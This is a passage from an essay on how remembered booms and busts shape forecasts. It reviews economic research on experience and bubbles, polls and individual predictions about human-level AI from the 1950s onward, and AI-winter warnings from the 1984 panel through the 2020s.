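How close someone was to the damage matters too. In research on unemployment that Malmendier reviews, past national, state and personal unemployment all left people more pessimistic about their finances and less willing to spend, and personal unemployment had the strongest effect. Yet these experiences didn't predict lower later income once the economists accounted for current income, wealth and other usual predictors, so they kept affecting people's expectations well after they had stopped being useful for predicting income. Among AI veterans, founders of failed expert-system companies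 should therefore be more affected than professors who kept their posts.

### Where the memory helped and where it misled

The best evidence that experience helps comes from the technology bubble of the late 1990s. In *Inexperienced investors and bubbles*, Greenwood and Nagel (2009) compared mutual funds, using the manager's age as a stand-in for experience. Younger managers bought more technology shares after prices had risen, while older managers did not. Around the peak, younger managers had invested more heavily in technology than older managers of similar funds, so they were more exposed when prices collapsed.

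Age is a rough measure of experience, and a younger manager may have had other reasons to buy, such as a reputation to build. Some investors also bought shares they knew were overpriced, which can be profitable if others keep buying for a while. Stanford GSB's *When it's Rational to Buy Irrationally Priced Stocks* describes research by Markus Brunnermeier and Nagel, who concluded that hedge fund managers understood that technology shares were overpriced. Investors' holdings are therefore an imperfect record of their expectations, and some of the young managers may have been less naive than their portfolios suggest. The trend-chasing still looks like a lack of experience, especially since their older colleagues didn't do it.

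Memories of 1970s inflation misled many American home buyers when they chose between fixed-rate mortgages and adjustable-rate ones, whose rates rise and fall with the market. Malmendier reports that people who had lived through more inflation overestimated future interest rates and chose fixed rates even when adjustable rates were a better deal. For households that would otherwise have chosen an adjustable rate, the mistake cost $8,000 to $16,000 over the time they expected to stay in the house. In the late 1980s alone, baby boomers took out about a million more fixed-rate mortgages than the costs justified, and overpaid by some $14 billion.

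These buyers' forecasts of interest rates were too high, which is an error whatever they chose to do about it. Choosing a fixed rate was not necessarily a mistake, because a fixed rate is insurance, which tends to look like a waste of money when the disaster doesn't happen. If inflation had returned in 1990, the buyers would have seemed wise.

Experience also affects experts' expectations. In *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, Malmendier, Nagel and Yan studied every member since 1951 of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Although a professional staff prepares forecasts for the members, those who had lived through more inflation still predicted more of it, gave speeches that were tougher on inflation and were more likely to vote for higher rates than the committee chose. In data from 1992 to 2007, members' experience accounted for about 35 percent of the variation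 in how far their forecasts departed from the staff's. Some of this relationship may result from the calculation itself, which subtracts the staff forecast from both of the quantities it compares. But the relationship also holds when the economists adjust for differences between meetings.

Earlier research had found that members' predictions tended to be less accurate when they departed from the staff forecast. Malmendier combines the two findings and concludes that personal experience led the members to forecast worse. This is the closest thing in the literature to a scored test of veteran experts. But it covers a period when American inflation stayed fairly low, so people who feared a return of the 1970s had little chance to be right.

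### Bubbles in the laboratory

Economists can rarely make a clean comparison between experienced and inexperienced people in real markets. In a laboratory, they can give experience to some participants but not others, and they know exactly what an asset is worth.

In *Bubbles and Experience*, Dufwenberg, Lindqvist and Moore (2003) ran ten sessions, each with six students trading an artificial asset. The asset lasted ten periods and paid either 0 or 20 cents after each one, with equal probability. With *k* periods left, it was worth 10*k* cents on average, and every trader had the information to work that out. Inexperienced traders in such markets often bid the price far above this value before it crashes.

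In each of ten sessions, the same six students traded through three complete rounds. Before a fourth round, the economists replaced two of them with novices in half the sessions and four of them in the other half. They measured how closely prices followed the asset's real value on a scale from 0 to 1. The average fit was 0.37 in the first round, 0.64 in the third and 0.65 in the fourth. Prices stayed close to the real value even in the sessions with four novices. Experienced traders also earned about $2 more than novices in the fourth round, when expected earnings were $8.

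When the economists described the design at a conference and asked roughly thirty colleagues to guess the outcome, most did not anticipate this result and predicted bubbles in both kinds of session. But the samples were small, and in three of the ten sessions the fourth-round fit was below 0.15. In the 2003 draft, Dufwenberg and colleagues wrote that bubbles "do not occur" with experienced traders present. In the published version of 2005, they weakened this to "substantially abated".

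Reading about bubbles appears to teach people less than trading through one, as the students did. In an earlier experiment that Dufwenberg and colleagues mention, some traders prepared by reading a scientific paper on laboratory bubbles. Bubbles formed anyway, except in a market where traders could bet on a fall in price. In the other markets, the paper's readers may have known that the price was too high without being able to profit from it. This evidence is slight, but it comes from one of the few tests of whether reading about a bubble can replace living through one.

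Other experiments show that this benefit can disappear. In *Thar She Blows*, Hussam, Porter and Smith (2008) ran 28 sessions and waited until experienced traders had learned to price an asset properly. They then gave the traders much more cash and made the asset's payments more uncertain, and the bubble came back. They concluded that experience prevents bubbles only if conditions stay much the same as when people learned.

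A steady inflow of newcomers can also cancel the effect. In a later experiment with the same main title, *Bubbles and Experience*, newcomers replaced one-third or two-thirds of the traders at each repetition, and bubbles had not shrunk significantly by the third. Many newcomers have entered AI since 2012, so a few veterans may do little to restrain the field even if they are right.

Laboratory results of this kind often fail to replicate. In *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?*, Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues repeated experiments from four well-known studies, with 1,544 participants in 166 markets. Only 3 of the 14 originally statistically significant results replicated, including the benefit of experience. FORRT's *Thar She Blows*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, quotes the project's finding of "substantially reduced" mispricing when participants repeated a market.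 That supports the basic effect of experience, but not necessarily the return of the bubble after a shock.

*Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles* (Kopányi-Peuker and Weber, 2018) reports a contrary result that is more relevant to forecasters. In one experiment, participants traded. In another, they only forecast prices, and a computer traded for them. Large bubbles kept forming in both as participants gained experience. Experience therefore doesn't guarantee better forecasts, even in a simple market that people see several times in an afternoon.

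### From investors to scientists

The Fed's policymakers were influenced by their own histories despite their training and access to information, so there is little reason to expect AI researchers to be exempt. The pattern of fading weights probably carries over too, since Malmendier and Nagel found similar weights for shares and inflation. The exact numbers are much less certain, because share prices and inflation are single quantities that anyone can look up, while AI progress has no agreed measure and two researchers may remember the same year quite differently.

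Memories of an AI winter should affect some forecasts more than others. *Depression Babies* found that people's experience of share returns affected whether they bought shares but not whether they bought bonds, while experience of bond returns affected only bond buying. If scientists' memories have similarly specific effects, losing a grant in 1989 should make a researcher more worried about funding without changing their capability forecasts much. Someone who spent those years trying to fix a brittle expert system could be sceptical about what AI systems can do but relaxed about funding. A study that only recorded whether people had worked in AI during a winter would mix these two groups together.

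AI researchers also get much less feedback than laboratory traders. A trader sees a bubble form and burst in about half an hour, and can try again with the same asset. A researcher might see two booms in a career, based on different technology, and wait decades to find out whether a forecast was right. The experiments suggest that experience helps most when people repeat the same task under the same conditions, which AI veterans have rarely been able to do.

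The change from expert systems to neural networks is at least as large as the change that brought bubbles back in the experiment by Hussam and colleagues. People may still apply old lessons after such a change. Malmendier describes research which found that immigrants to the United States who had lived through high inflation in their home countries were more likely to buy a house, apparently to protect themselves against inflation, even though they now lived in a different economy. An AI veteran could likewise expect neural networks to fail the way expert systems did.

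Surveys that compare AI researchers by career length are more direct evidence, but respondents may not state the dates they actually expect.

### Forecasts and reputation

A researcher who saw colleagues lose grants after promising too much may have learned that bold forecasts are dangerous. That can change what the researcher says in public without changing what they privately think of the technology.

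Suppose a researcher has to announce a single date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Each year by which the date proves too early costs three times as much, in reputation, as each year by which it proves too late. Let *F* be the researcher's own probability that HLMI arrives by the announced date. Moving that date one year later saves three units of cost if HLMI has not arrived by then, which has probability 1 − *F*, and adds one unit if it has, which has probability *F*. It is worth moving the date later until the two balance:

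3(1 − *F*) = *F*, so *F* = 3/4

The best date to announce is therefore the 75th percentile of the researcher's beliefs, the date by which they think HLMI is 75 percent likely to have arrived. The median would be best only if both errors were equally bad. In general, if predicting too early is *c* times as bad as predicting too late, the best choice is the date at which the probability reaches *c*/(*c* + 1). If predicting too early is nine times as bad, that date is the 90th percentile.

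This can make a large difference, because one person's probabilities for when HLMI will arrive can be spread over decades. Imagine someone who gives it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2032, 50 percent by 2040 and 75 percent by 2055. If predicting too early hurts them three times as much as predicting too late, they would announce 2055, fifteen years after their median. The founder of an AI company might have the same beliefs but lose three times as much by predicting too late, since investors would go elsewhere. The founder would announce 2032, and an audience would think the two disagreed by 23 years.

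The same penalty affects yes-or-no forecasts. If researchers are penalized three times as heavily for wrongly predicting that a milestone will arrive as for wrongly predicting that it won't, they should say "yes" only when they think it more than 75 percent likely. A researcher who privately gives a breakthrough a 70 percent chance would publicly predict that it won't happen.

Nobody appears to have measured how the penalty AI researchers face for predicting progress too early compares with the penalty for predicting it too late. People still quote Simon's and Minsky's early optimism, which suggests that predicting too soon can do lasting damage to a reputation. But people also still quote Krugman's dismissal of the internet, so excessive caution can be damaging too. The penalty may also depend on the person. A researcher who has warned of a winter for years might find it more embarrassing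 to forecast an early date than to miss a breakthrough.

One way to detect this is to ask the same people for dates both anonymously and under their own names. If veterans gave later dates only under their own names, the difference would reflect concern for their reputations. If their anonymous dates were also later than those of newcomers of the same age, memory would be a better explanation. Asking for a full set of probabilities instead of one date would also help, because a researcher could then report a 25 percent chance by 2032 without risking their reputation on that date.

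## What AI researchers predicted after the first disappointments, 1973 to 2012

The AI researchers who made bold public forecasts in the 1950s and 1960s saw them fail, and for the next twenty years few of their colleagues predicted any dates. Their caution about human-level machines proved right for the rest of the century. It was less useful around 2010, just before programs suddenly improved at speech recognition and the board game Go.

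### The forecasts that failed

In a 1957 talk written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics took seriously. He also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about programs (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020).

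Simon had some evidence. One program could find proofs of theorems, another had learned to tell two printed characters apart, and a third played "a pretty fair game of checkers". He warned the audience that such successes were still very few, but he extrapolated from them, and his chess prediction came true thirty years late.

Muehlhauser traced how I. J. Good kept revising his forecasts. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, around 1994, give or take ten years. That was 24 years away, compared with 20 in his 1959 guess. Good had noticed that progress was slow, but he adjusted his forecasts far too little.

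### How far the field lowered its expectations

The earliest known poll on human-level AI suggests that many researchers were already much more cautious than Simon or Good. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with adult human intelligence. Michie (1973) reported their answers in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. In 2006, 123 people answered a similar question at a Dartmouth College conference held fifty years after the founding workshop.

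| Human-level AI will arrive | 1972 poll | 2006 poll |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years (1972) or 25 years (2006) | 27% | 7% |
| Later, but within 50 years | 32% | 11% |
| In more than 50 years | 42% | 41% |
| Never | Not an option | 41% |

The 1972 percentages come from Muehlhauser. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) also gives the results as percentages, but they add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, says in its summary *Michie Survey* that little else is known about the poll, including whether Michie ran it.

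These scientists answered the poll before the Lighthill report came out and before Britain cut its funding for AI research, so their caution can't have come from remembering that downturn. But they had seen sixteen years of slow progress since the Dartmouth workshop, along with the failure of machine translation.

It is unclear whether AI researchers had ever been more optimistic than they were in Michie's poll, because nobody polled them in 1960. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that 63 people answered the poll's question about human-level AI, while the main collection of AI forecasts contains only eleven others from before 1980. Most early papers gave no dates, so Simon and Minsky may have been unusual from the start. If so, the poll shows what ordinary researchers had thought all along.

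By 2006, the share who expected human-level AI within 50 years had fallen from nearly 60 percent to 19 percent. The audience polled that year included all the surviving members of the 1956 workshop and many other prominent researchers, but also graduate students who had never seen a downturn. Some of the fall is probably due to the wording. The 2006 question asked when machines would simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence", so anyone who expected a single exception could answer "never". On the same day, 46 percent of those who answered another question thought scientists would understand the brain's architecture well enough within 50 years to simulate human thought on a machine, and only 14 percent said that would never happen.

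Müller and Bostrom's own survey, from 2012 and 2013, makes the 2006 result look even less reliable. Half of their 170 respondents saw at least an even chance of machines that could do most human jobs by 2040, and only 4 percent said the chance would never reach 50 percent. But 72 of the respondents were from conferences on building general AI and were likely to be optimists. Among the 29 from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors, the median date for an even chance was 2050. Nothing that happened between 2006 and 2012 obviously explains a change from "more than 50 years or never" to "about 40 years", and the two polls asked different people about different things.

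Between the polls of 1972 and 2006, researchers said very little in public about when human-level AI would arrive. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed it as possible within a few decades, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. The collection he used has only three dated forecasts by individuals from 1971 to 1992, all based on trends in computing power.

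The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, and some researchers were already uneasy. Patrick Winston of MIT told Fortune in 1982 that AI researchers were "being whipsawed by our history". He said they had been driven to exaggerate when money was short, and he now feared that a fad would raise romantic expectations and lead to another disappointment. Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank complained in 1984 that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. A panel of senior researchers that year gave the AI winter its name.

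This is good evidence that remembered failure changed what people said, but weaker evidence that it changed what they believed, since someone who privately expected human-level AI by 2000 had good reason to keep quiet in 1980. Some of the silence may also reflect gaps in the collection, because Muehlhauser came across several forecasts it had missed.

### What the collected forecasts can show

The same collection has also been used as evidence that forecasters learned nothing. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyzed 95 forecasts, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range and the median answer from a group. About a third predicted human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made, and the 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed followed a similar pattern. If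 forecasters tend to predict AI in about twenty years whenever they are writing, their forecasts give little information about when it will arrive.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether people predict that AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in the hope that it will save them. Such a habit would push older people's dates earlier and could hide any caution that veterans had learned. The test suggested that the habit is weak, if it exists at all. Of the 55 forecasts for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the expected death. About 17 percent would have done so by chance if the forecasts had been spread evenly from thirty years before that date to thirty years after. An earlier version of the test, in Armstrong's 2012 post *AI timeline predictions*, found 6 out of 37.

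Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made nearly identical forecasts, was a mistake. It would suggest that expertise doesn't help in forecasting AI. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they took a spreadsheet column to show whether an expert had made each forecast, when it actually showed whether the forecast relied on expert authority. As a result, Good and the roboticist Hans Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made this error, and Armstrong later sorted the forecasts by the type of person who made them.

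| Forecaster | AI 10–25 years away | AI over 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers trying to build general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The people most committed to general AI predicted the earliest dates, while mainstream AI researchers were more cautious, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse".

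Muehlhauser warned that most of the individual forecasts came from three narrow sources, which is a more serious problem than the spreadsheet error. The organization that commissioned the search had close ties to one of these sources, the futurists of the 1990s, and might have found quite different forecasts if its staff had come from machine learning. The rules for inclusion also skewed the sample. Early sceptics often said that AI was impossible, and the analysis left them out because they gave no date. It also counted all the answers to the 1972 poll as one forecast.

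Public forecasts also tend to be more optimistic than the field as a whole. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts guesses that the median date is up to a decade earlier in voluntary statements than in surveys, and that asking a group selected for optimism makes it about two decades earlier. The steady prediction of "twenty years away" could therefore have come from a changing handful of optimists, while most researchers had become cautious and said nothing. The polls are small and inconsistent, but they are a better guide than public forecasts to what the field had learned.

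### Was the caution accurate?

Predictions that human-level AI was far off stayed accurate for a long time. If each answer in the 1972 poll counts as a yes-or-no forecast, the 27 percent who expected human-level AI within 20 years had been proved wrong by 1992, while the other 73 percent could still be right. The 50-year answers failed in 2022, leaving the 42 percent who had said it would take longer.

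The 1972 group looks better when judged by the size of its errors. Suppose high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives in 2047, the median date in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. The median answer in 1972 was 50 years, or 2022, which would be 25 years too early, while Good's predicted date of 1978 would be 69 years too early. However, the 1972 poll offered few choices, and some people who chose 50 years may have meant 35.

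The 2006 audience may have been too cautious. Four-fifths of them said machines would take more than 50 years to pass their test or would never pass it, and they would be wrong if machines passed it before 2056. HLMI arriving in 2047 would be evidence against them, though their test used a different standard, "every other aspect" of intelligence. They answered after two decades of low interest in AI and shortly before deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, took off in 2012.

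Forecasts by experts who worked on particular abilities are a better test, because their outcomes are now known. Speech Technology's *Opening Keynote at Voice Search 2009 Looks to Future of Technology* (2009) reports that a senior Google engineer told the conference that in speech "trends are incremental". He thought the technology matured steadily rather than through sudden breakthroughs. That was a fair description of the previous twenty years, but Hinton's success in speech recognition came that same year, and neural networks soon replaced much of the technology the engineer was describing.

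Judging by a long-running survey, speech researchers as a group seem to have been slow to anticipate this breakthrough. In 1997, attendees at a leading speech recognition workshop estimated when twelve possible future events would happen, and the 2003 round added eight more events (Moore 2005, *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*). *Progress and prospects for speech technology* (Moore 2011) compares those two rounds with a third, held in 2009. Optimism rose dramatically only in the 2021 round, well after the breakthrough.

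The experts judged the difficulty of machine translation well but were less reliable about the solution. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, correctly wrote in 1963 that first-rate translation would require a computer to have some primitive notion of meaning, and that this "may take some time". Ten years later Michie went further, writing that only "knowledge-based systems" could solve the problem. In an example he took from Terry Winograd, city councilmen refuse a permit to some women "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated revolution". A reader needs to know something about politics to tell who "they" are. But IBM's statistical methods succeeded without anyone writing down such knowledge, and later neural networks learned much of it from text. A forecaster who relied on Michie's claim would have watched the wrong methods for signs of progress.

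The only forecast for Go is an amateur's guess. A reader commenting on *AI timeline predictions* in 2012 expected computers to have beaten the best players "by 2030 or so". DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016, about 14 years earlier than that.

These cases make people look more pessimistic than they were, because speech, translation and Go are famous for their breakthroughs. A list of abilities that stayed hard, such as housework, would make the same caution look wise. The experts also may not have been thinking about past busts. The Google engineer was extending a recent trend, a reasonable method that fails when the technology changes.

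### Dreyfus and the technical case for doubt

Some people doubted the early forecasts before there were any disappointments to remember. The most thorough was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for RAND in 1965. He argued that people grasp a situation as a whole and notice what matters in it, while the programs of the time had to work through explicit rules and long lists of possibilities. He expected such programs to do well on simple problems and then stall.

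Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's report to be weak, partly because Dreyfus had written a dissertation on Heidegger, but judged it largely correct "for roughly the right reasons". AI researchers hardly responded at the time, and when they did, they often misrepresented the argument. Muehlhauser had the benefit of hindsight, and admits that he might have dismissed Dreyfus in 1965. Dreyfus also made his case harder to accept by writing that a "digital computer" could never do something when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the day. The broad claim has held up poorly, but the narrower one allows for neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules.

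A sceptic could be right about the delay and still not be worth listening to. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in a 1961 critique of AI that, among other things, Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out machine intelligence. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Muehlhauser found this argument unpersuasive, since human brains are intelligent whatever the theorem implies. Taube and Dreyfus would have scored equally well on a question such as "will there be human-level AI by 1980?", but only Dreyfus's reasoning would have helped anyone decide which later methods to take seriously.

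Shannon reached a similar view from inside the field. In 1961 he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a new kind of computer, in which no single component had a simple job and groups of them worked together, much as in a neural network. Yet in 1963 he expected no spectacular results from simulated nerve nets for a decade or two, because nobody knew how to connect them up, and he was right about that too. He also warned that forecasts are usually too conservative, because people extrapolate in straight lines while technology grows exponentially. Even so, he thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future".

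Even an outsider could see the limits of early AI by looking closely at the programs. At a panel in 1961, John Pierce, who later chaired the committee on machine translation, admitted that he was no expert on computers and described what they could not yet do. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false". Minsky then offered to bet on what the machines of the day might eventually do, and Pierce asked how long he would have to wait. Muehlhauser guesses that someone who had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject, mostly talking to optimists, could easily have believed them, while more than 40 hours of serious study would probably have led to a view like Pierce's or Shannon's. That person would have been studying the technology itself, since no AI winter had happened yet.

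### Moravec and the trend in computing power

Dreyfus could explain why the existing programs would fail, but he could not predict when better ones would succeed. Moravec tried to predict this, and made two of the three dated forecasts from 1971 to 1992. The AI scientist David Waltz made the third.

The method has three steps. The forecaster estimates how many operations a second the brain performs, measures how quickly computers are improving, and works out when the two will meet. If a computer now performs *C* operations a second, the brain performs *B*, and computers of the same price double in speed every *T* years, the number of years until they match is

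*T* × log₂(*B*/*C*)

This formula is attractive because a bad estimate of the brain's computing power does limited harm. If matching the brain takes a thousand times as many operations per second as the forecaster thought, computers must double in speed about ten more times, which adds 15 years if each doubling takes 18 months. An error in the doubling time is more serious because it affects every doubling in the forecast.

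In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec expected a ten-million-dollar supercomputer to match the brain's power by 2010 and a thousand-dollar personal computer to match it by 2030. Supercomputers did reach the speed he had in mind by 2010. That hardware forecast was impressive, especially since he made it shortly before the AI industry collapsed. But none of those supercomputers had human-level intelligence, so his 2010 date was too early as a forecast of intelligence.

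Armstrong and Sotala explain the gap by distinguishing "grind", work that needs only time and money, from "insight", which needs new ideas. People predict grind fairly well. Even the predicted release dates of video games, which take considerable creative effort, are seldom wildly wrong. But mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will solve a major problem, because they can't tell when someone will have the necessary idea. Extrapolating computing power is a sound way to date human-level AI only if no new ideas are required, and forecasters who used it often didn't show that this was the case. The trend may also end. Bostrom made a similar argument in the late 1990s in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, but accepted that computing power must eventually stop doubling regularly.

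Moravec was right that computing power was holding the field back, as the later success of backpropagation showed. The falling price of computing was a reason to expect neural networks to improve eventually, but AI's reputation offered no such reason. A forecaster in 1988 who believed both Dreyfus and Moravec would have expected hand-written rules to fail and some other method to succeed once computers were much faster. Remembering the failures of the 1960s could have supported only the first of these expectations.

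## Warnings of an AI winter since 1984 and how they turned out

AI researchers in the early 1980s said little about when machines would match people, but some of them warned that the money would run out. Patrick Winston's 1982 remark about being "whipsawed by our history" was an early warning of another disappointment. The Fortune article that quoted him, in a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, blamed earlier disappointments partly on the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that once a simple program worked, a truly intelligent one would soon follow. Hans Moravec later recalled that researchers who had promised DARPA too much in grant proposals felt they couldn't promise less the next time, so they promised more.

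Winston gave no date, but the bust came about five years later.

### The 1984 panel

The most famous warning came from a panel at an AI conference in Austin, Texas, in 1984. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of that panel. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the conference was starting to feel like a trade show, and that anyone who could claim a few months of AI experience could find a well-paid job.

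Drew McDermott, who opened the discussion, described an "AI Winter" in which every start-up would fail within five years, but only as a worst case. He said that neither this nor a milder version was very likely. He wanted researchers to prevent a winter by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

Roger Schank, McDermott's colleague at Yale, said yes when a former student asked him whether doomsday was coming. Large companies such as Xerox and Exxon were setting up AI groups, but there were so few trained researchers that many of the staff had done little more than read a book on the subject. Schank thought these groups would disappoint their employers, whose presidents would then complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense. This could happen even if the technology worked but took longer than expected.

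The other speakers were calmer. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a "shakeout" among hardware makers and expert-system companies, but thought government funding would last and probably grow. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State suggested there might be an "AI dusk", in which the bubble shrank without bursting. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had designed XCON, doubted that disappointed customers would withdraw their support and thought they would become better informed. Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for Science, expected the sensational news coverage to pass.

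So only one of the six panelists predicted a disaster. Schank and Drew McDermott had both worked in AI during the 1970s but disagreed about whether a winter was likely, so remembering that decade did not lead them to the same forecast.

People have since misremembered the panel. Minsky wasn't on it, though an older version of Wikipedia's article *AI winter* credits the warning to Schank and Marvin Minsky. That version also describes a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press and then to funders, but Schank told the audience that the press was "completely and utterly irrelevant". Both men criticized expert systems in *Fortune* that year, which may be why people linked their names.

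### What the panel got right

Haigh concludes that by the end of the decade the worst case was happening "just as described". That is true of the general pattern, but the four best-known expert-system firms lasted until at least 1998, and DARPA kept paying for speech recognition.

Schank was right that companies without trained staff would struggle. His idea that their presidents would turn the Pentagon against AI has less support, because disappointing projects and wider budget cuts are enough to explain DARPA's retreat. Ohlander correctly predicted the shakeout but was wrong about government funding. John McDermott was too confident about funding, but he was right that the list of useful AI systems would be much longer within a few years.

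An audience member from a Fortune 50 company said its small AI group was already trying to drop the term "AI" to keep expectations under control.

The panel made few testable claims about capabilities. One questioner asked whether AI would succeed commercially within ten to fifteen years or take longer, and nobody gave a date. Schank came closest to a capability forecast, but it was too vague to score. He recalled telling a colleague in 1974 that he could solve certain hard problems in ten years, and said he now thought he might not solve them in fifty.

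Chandrasekaran thought AI needed more than additional rules and faster computers. This was a good criticism of expert systems, but someone who later applied it to neural networks would have badly underestimated them.

### The warnings of 2015 to 2019

The warnings since 2012 are easier to compare if each is judged by whether annual AI investment fell by at least half and whether capabilities stalled, meaning that the leading systems improved little for a couple of years. Most of the warnings have no deadline, but five years is a reasonable one because Winston's warning came about five years before the bust.

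Schank was among the first to warn again. In *The fraudulent claims made by IBM about Watson and AI*, Schank (2015) attacked IBM's advertisements for its question-answering program, Watson, and ended with the words "AI winter is coming soon." In one advertisement, IBM presented Watson as reading 800 million pages a second and identifying "love fades" as a theme of Bob Dylan's songs. Schank remembered Dylan as a protest singer, and argued that a program that counted words couldn't know he was one without understanding the background.

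He was right to doubt the product. IBM lost billions trying to build a healthcare business on Watson, according to another of Haigh's columns in Communications of the ACM. But the failure of one oversold product didn't mean the rest of the field would fail. In the same column, Haigh describes how machine-learning researchers exceeded expectations in one application after another during the 2010s.

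Schank's memory of the earlier winter is also questionable. In 2015 he wrote that it began in 1984 and that funding dried up. But at the 1984 panel, he quoted an ARPA official who complained of having more research money than researchers to spend it on.

Jordan Pollack, a computer scientist at Brandeis University who was already doing research in the late 1980s, drew the same conclusion from Watson. In *Re Exposé of IBM Watson* (2017), he called it "just the first snow flurries of the coming AI winter".

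In 2018 the warnings were mostly about self-driving cars. In *AI winter is well on its way*, Piekniewski (2018) argued that the optimistic account of deep learning had begun to fail, most visibly in self-driving cars. He had worked on AI since the 1990s, according to Data Science at Home's *Get ready for AI winter* (2018), so whether he experienced the last winter depends on when it ended.

Part of Piekniewski's evidence was that prominent AI researchers were posting less on Twitter. In the version VentureBeat published as *the ai winter is well on its way*, he showed that Andrew Ng's rate had fallen from 0.80 tweets a day in 2016 to 0.26 in early 2018. But Ng's rate had also fallen by almost half between 2014 and 2015, just before AlphaGo's victory, so it was a poor guide to AI progress.

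The post attracted nearly a quarter of a million views. In a follow-up, *AI winter*, Piekniewski (2018) took the first post's popularity as almost proof that something was going on behind the scenes. That popularity is better evidence that many people were ready to believe in a winter.

There was better evidence for doubts about self-driving cars. In Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*, Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, estimated that companies would have to cut safety-driver interventions by more than 60 percent every year to launch in the early 2020s. The actual reduction was about 20 percent in some years and less than 10 percent in others. A hundredfold reduction takes about five years at 60 percent a year and about 21 years at 20 percent. Moore was right to doubt the schedules. Tesla, General Motors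 and Ford had promised autonomous cars for 2018, 2019 and 2021, respectively, and all three missed their dates. But the delays didn't cause a wider loss of interest in AI.

Other warnings relied on history. Mind Matters' *AI Winter Is Coming* (2018) claims that a wave of AI has crashed "roughly every decade since the late 1960s" and that research funding has collapsed each time. That would mean about five collapses by 2018, but historians count one or two winters. In a blog post, *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* (2019), a researcher found that much of the 1984 transcript read as if it were from 2019. The resemblance was real, but it did not mean that a bust would follow three years later, as one had after 1984.

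Researchers who discussed the limits of deep learning were not necessarily predicting a winter. Mind Matters (2019) reported that speakers at a leading conference had admitted that "the end is near", but the quotations are much milder. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said that systems learned "in a very narrow way" and needed far more data than people do. Both points were reasonable descriptions of the technology at the time. The narrowness turned out to be temporary, though, and within a few years people were using one language model for many different tasks.

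Only one of these warnings had a clear deadline. In December 2018, thomasnield forecast on a chat forum for programmers that a winter would come in two to five years, that is, between December 2020 and December 2023 (*So who believes the second AI winter is coming?*, 2018).

This warning came surprisingly close on funding. Global corporate investment in AI, including acquisitions, fell by a little over 40 percent between 2021 and 2023, according to the Stanford AI Index, the largest fall since 2012. But the field made some of its fastest progress in the same period, with ChatGPT released in November 2022 and the much more capable GPT-4 four months later.

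### Walls and bubbles since 2022

Later warnings were more often about the technology reaching its limits. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that making neural networks larger would not make them reliable, and that they needed to be combined with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI. Marcus finished his doctorate in 1993, so he experienced part of the winter firsthand, though from a neighboring field.

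Marcus's warning failed as a forecast of a stall. GPT-4 was a large improvement, and AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. His technical criticism can fairly be defended on the grounds that reliability is still a problem and that newer systems also use tools such as calculators and program code. But a reader who took the title literally would have expected far less progress.

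Marcus did better when he named specific tasks and a date. He forecast that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. jessicata, who scores AI predictions every year on LessWrong, judged this correct.

In early 2023 the investor William Eden argued on Twitter that AI had the marks of "a classic bubble". He thought the systems were too unreliable for most valuable work and too expensive to compete with web search, and that the world's supply of computing power would probably grow no more than another hundredfold. At the rates Epoch AI has estimated, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixtyfold between the end of 2022 and mid-2026, and would pass a hundred times its late-2022 level in early 2027. Eden's argument about cost was weaker. He cited estimates that a ChatGPT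 query cost three to five times as much as a web search, but if the price of a given ability falls 13-fold a year, a fivefold gap closes in about eight months.

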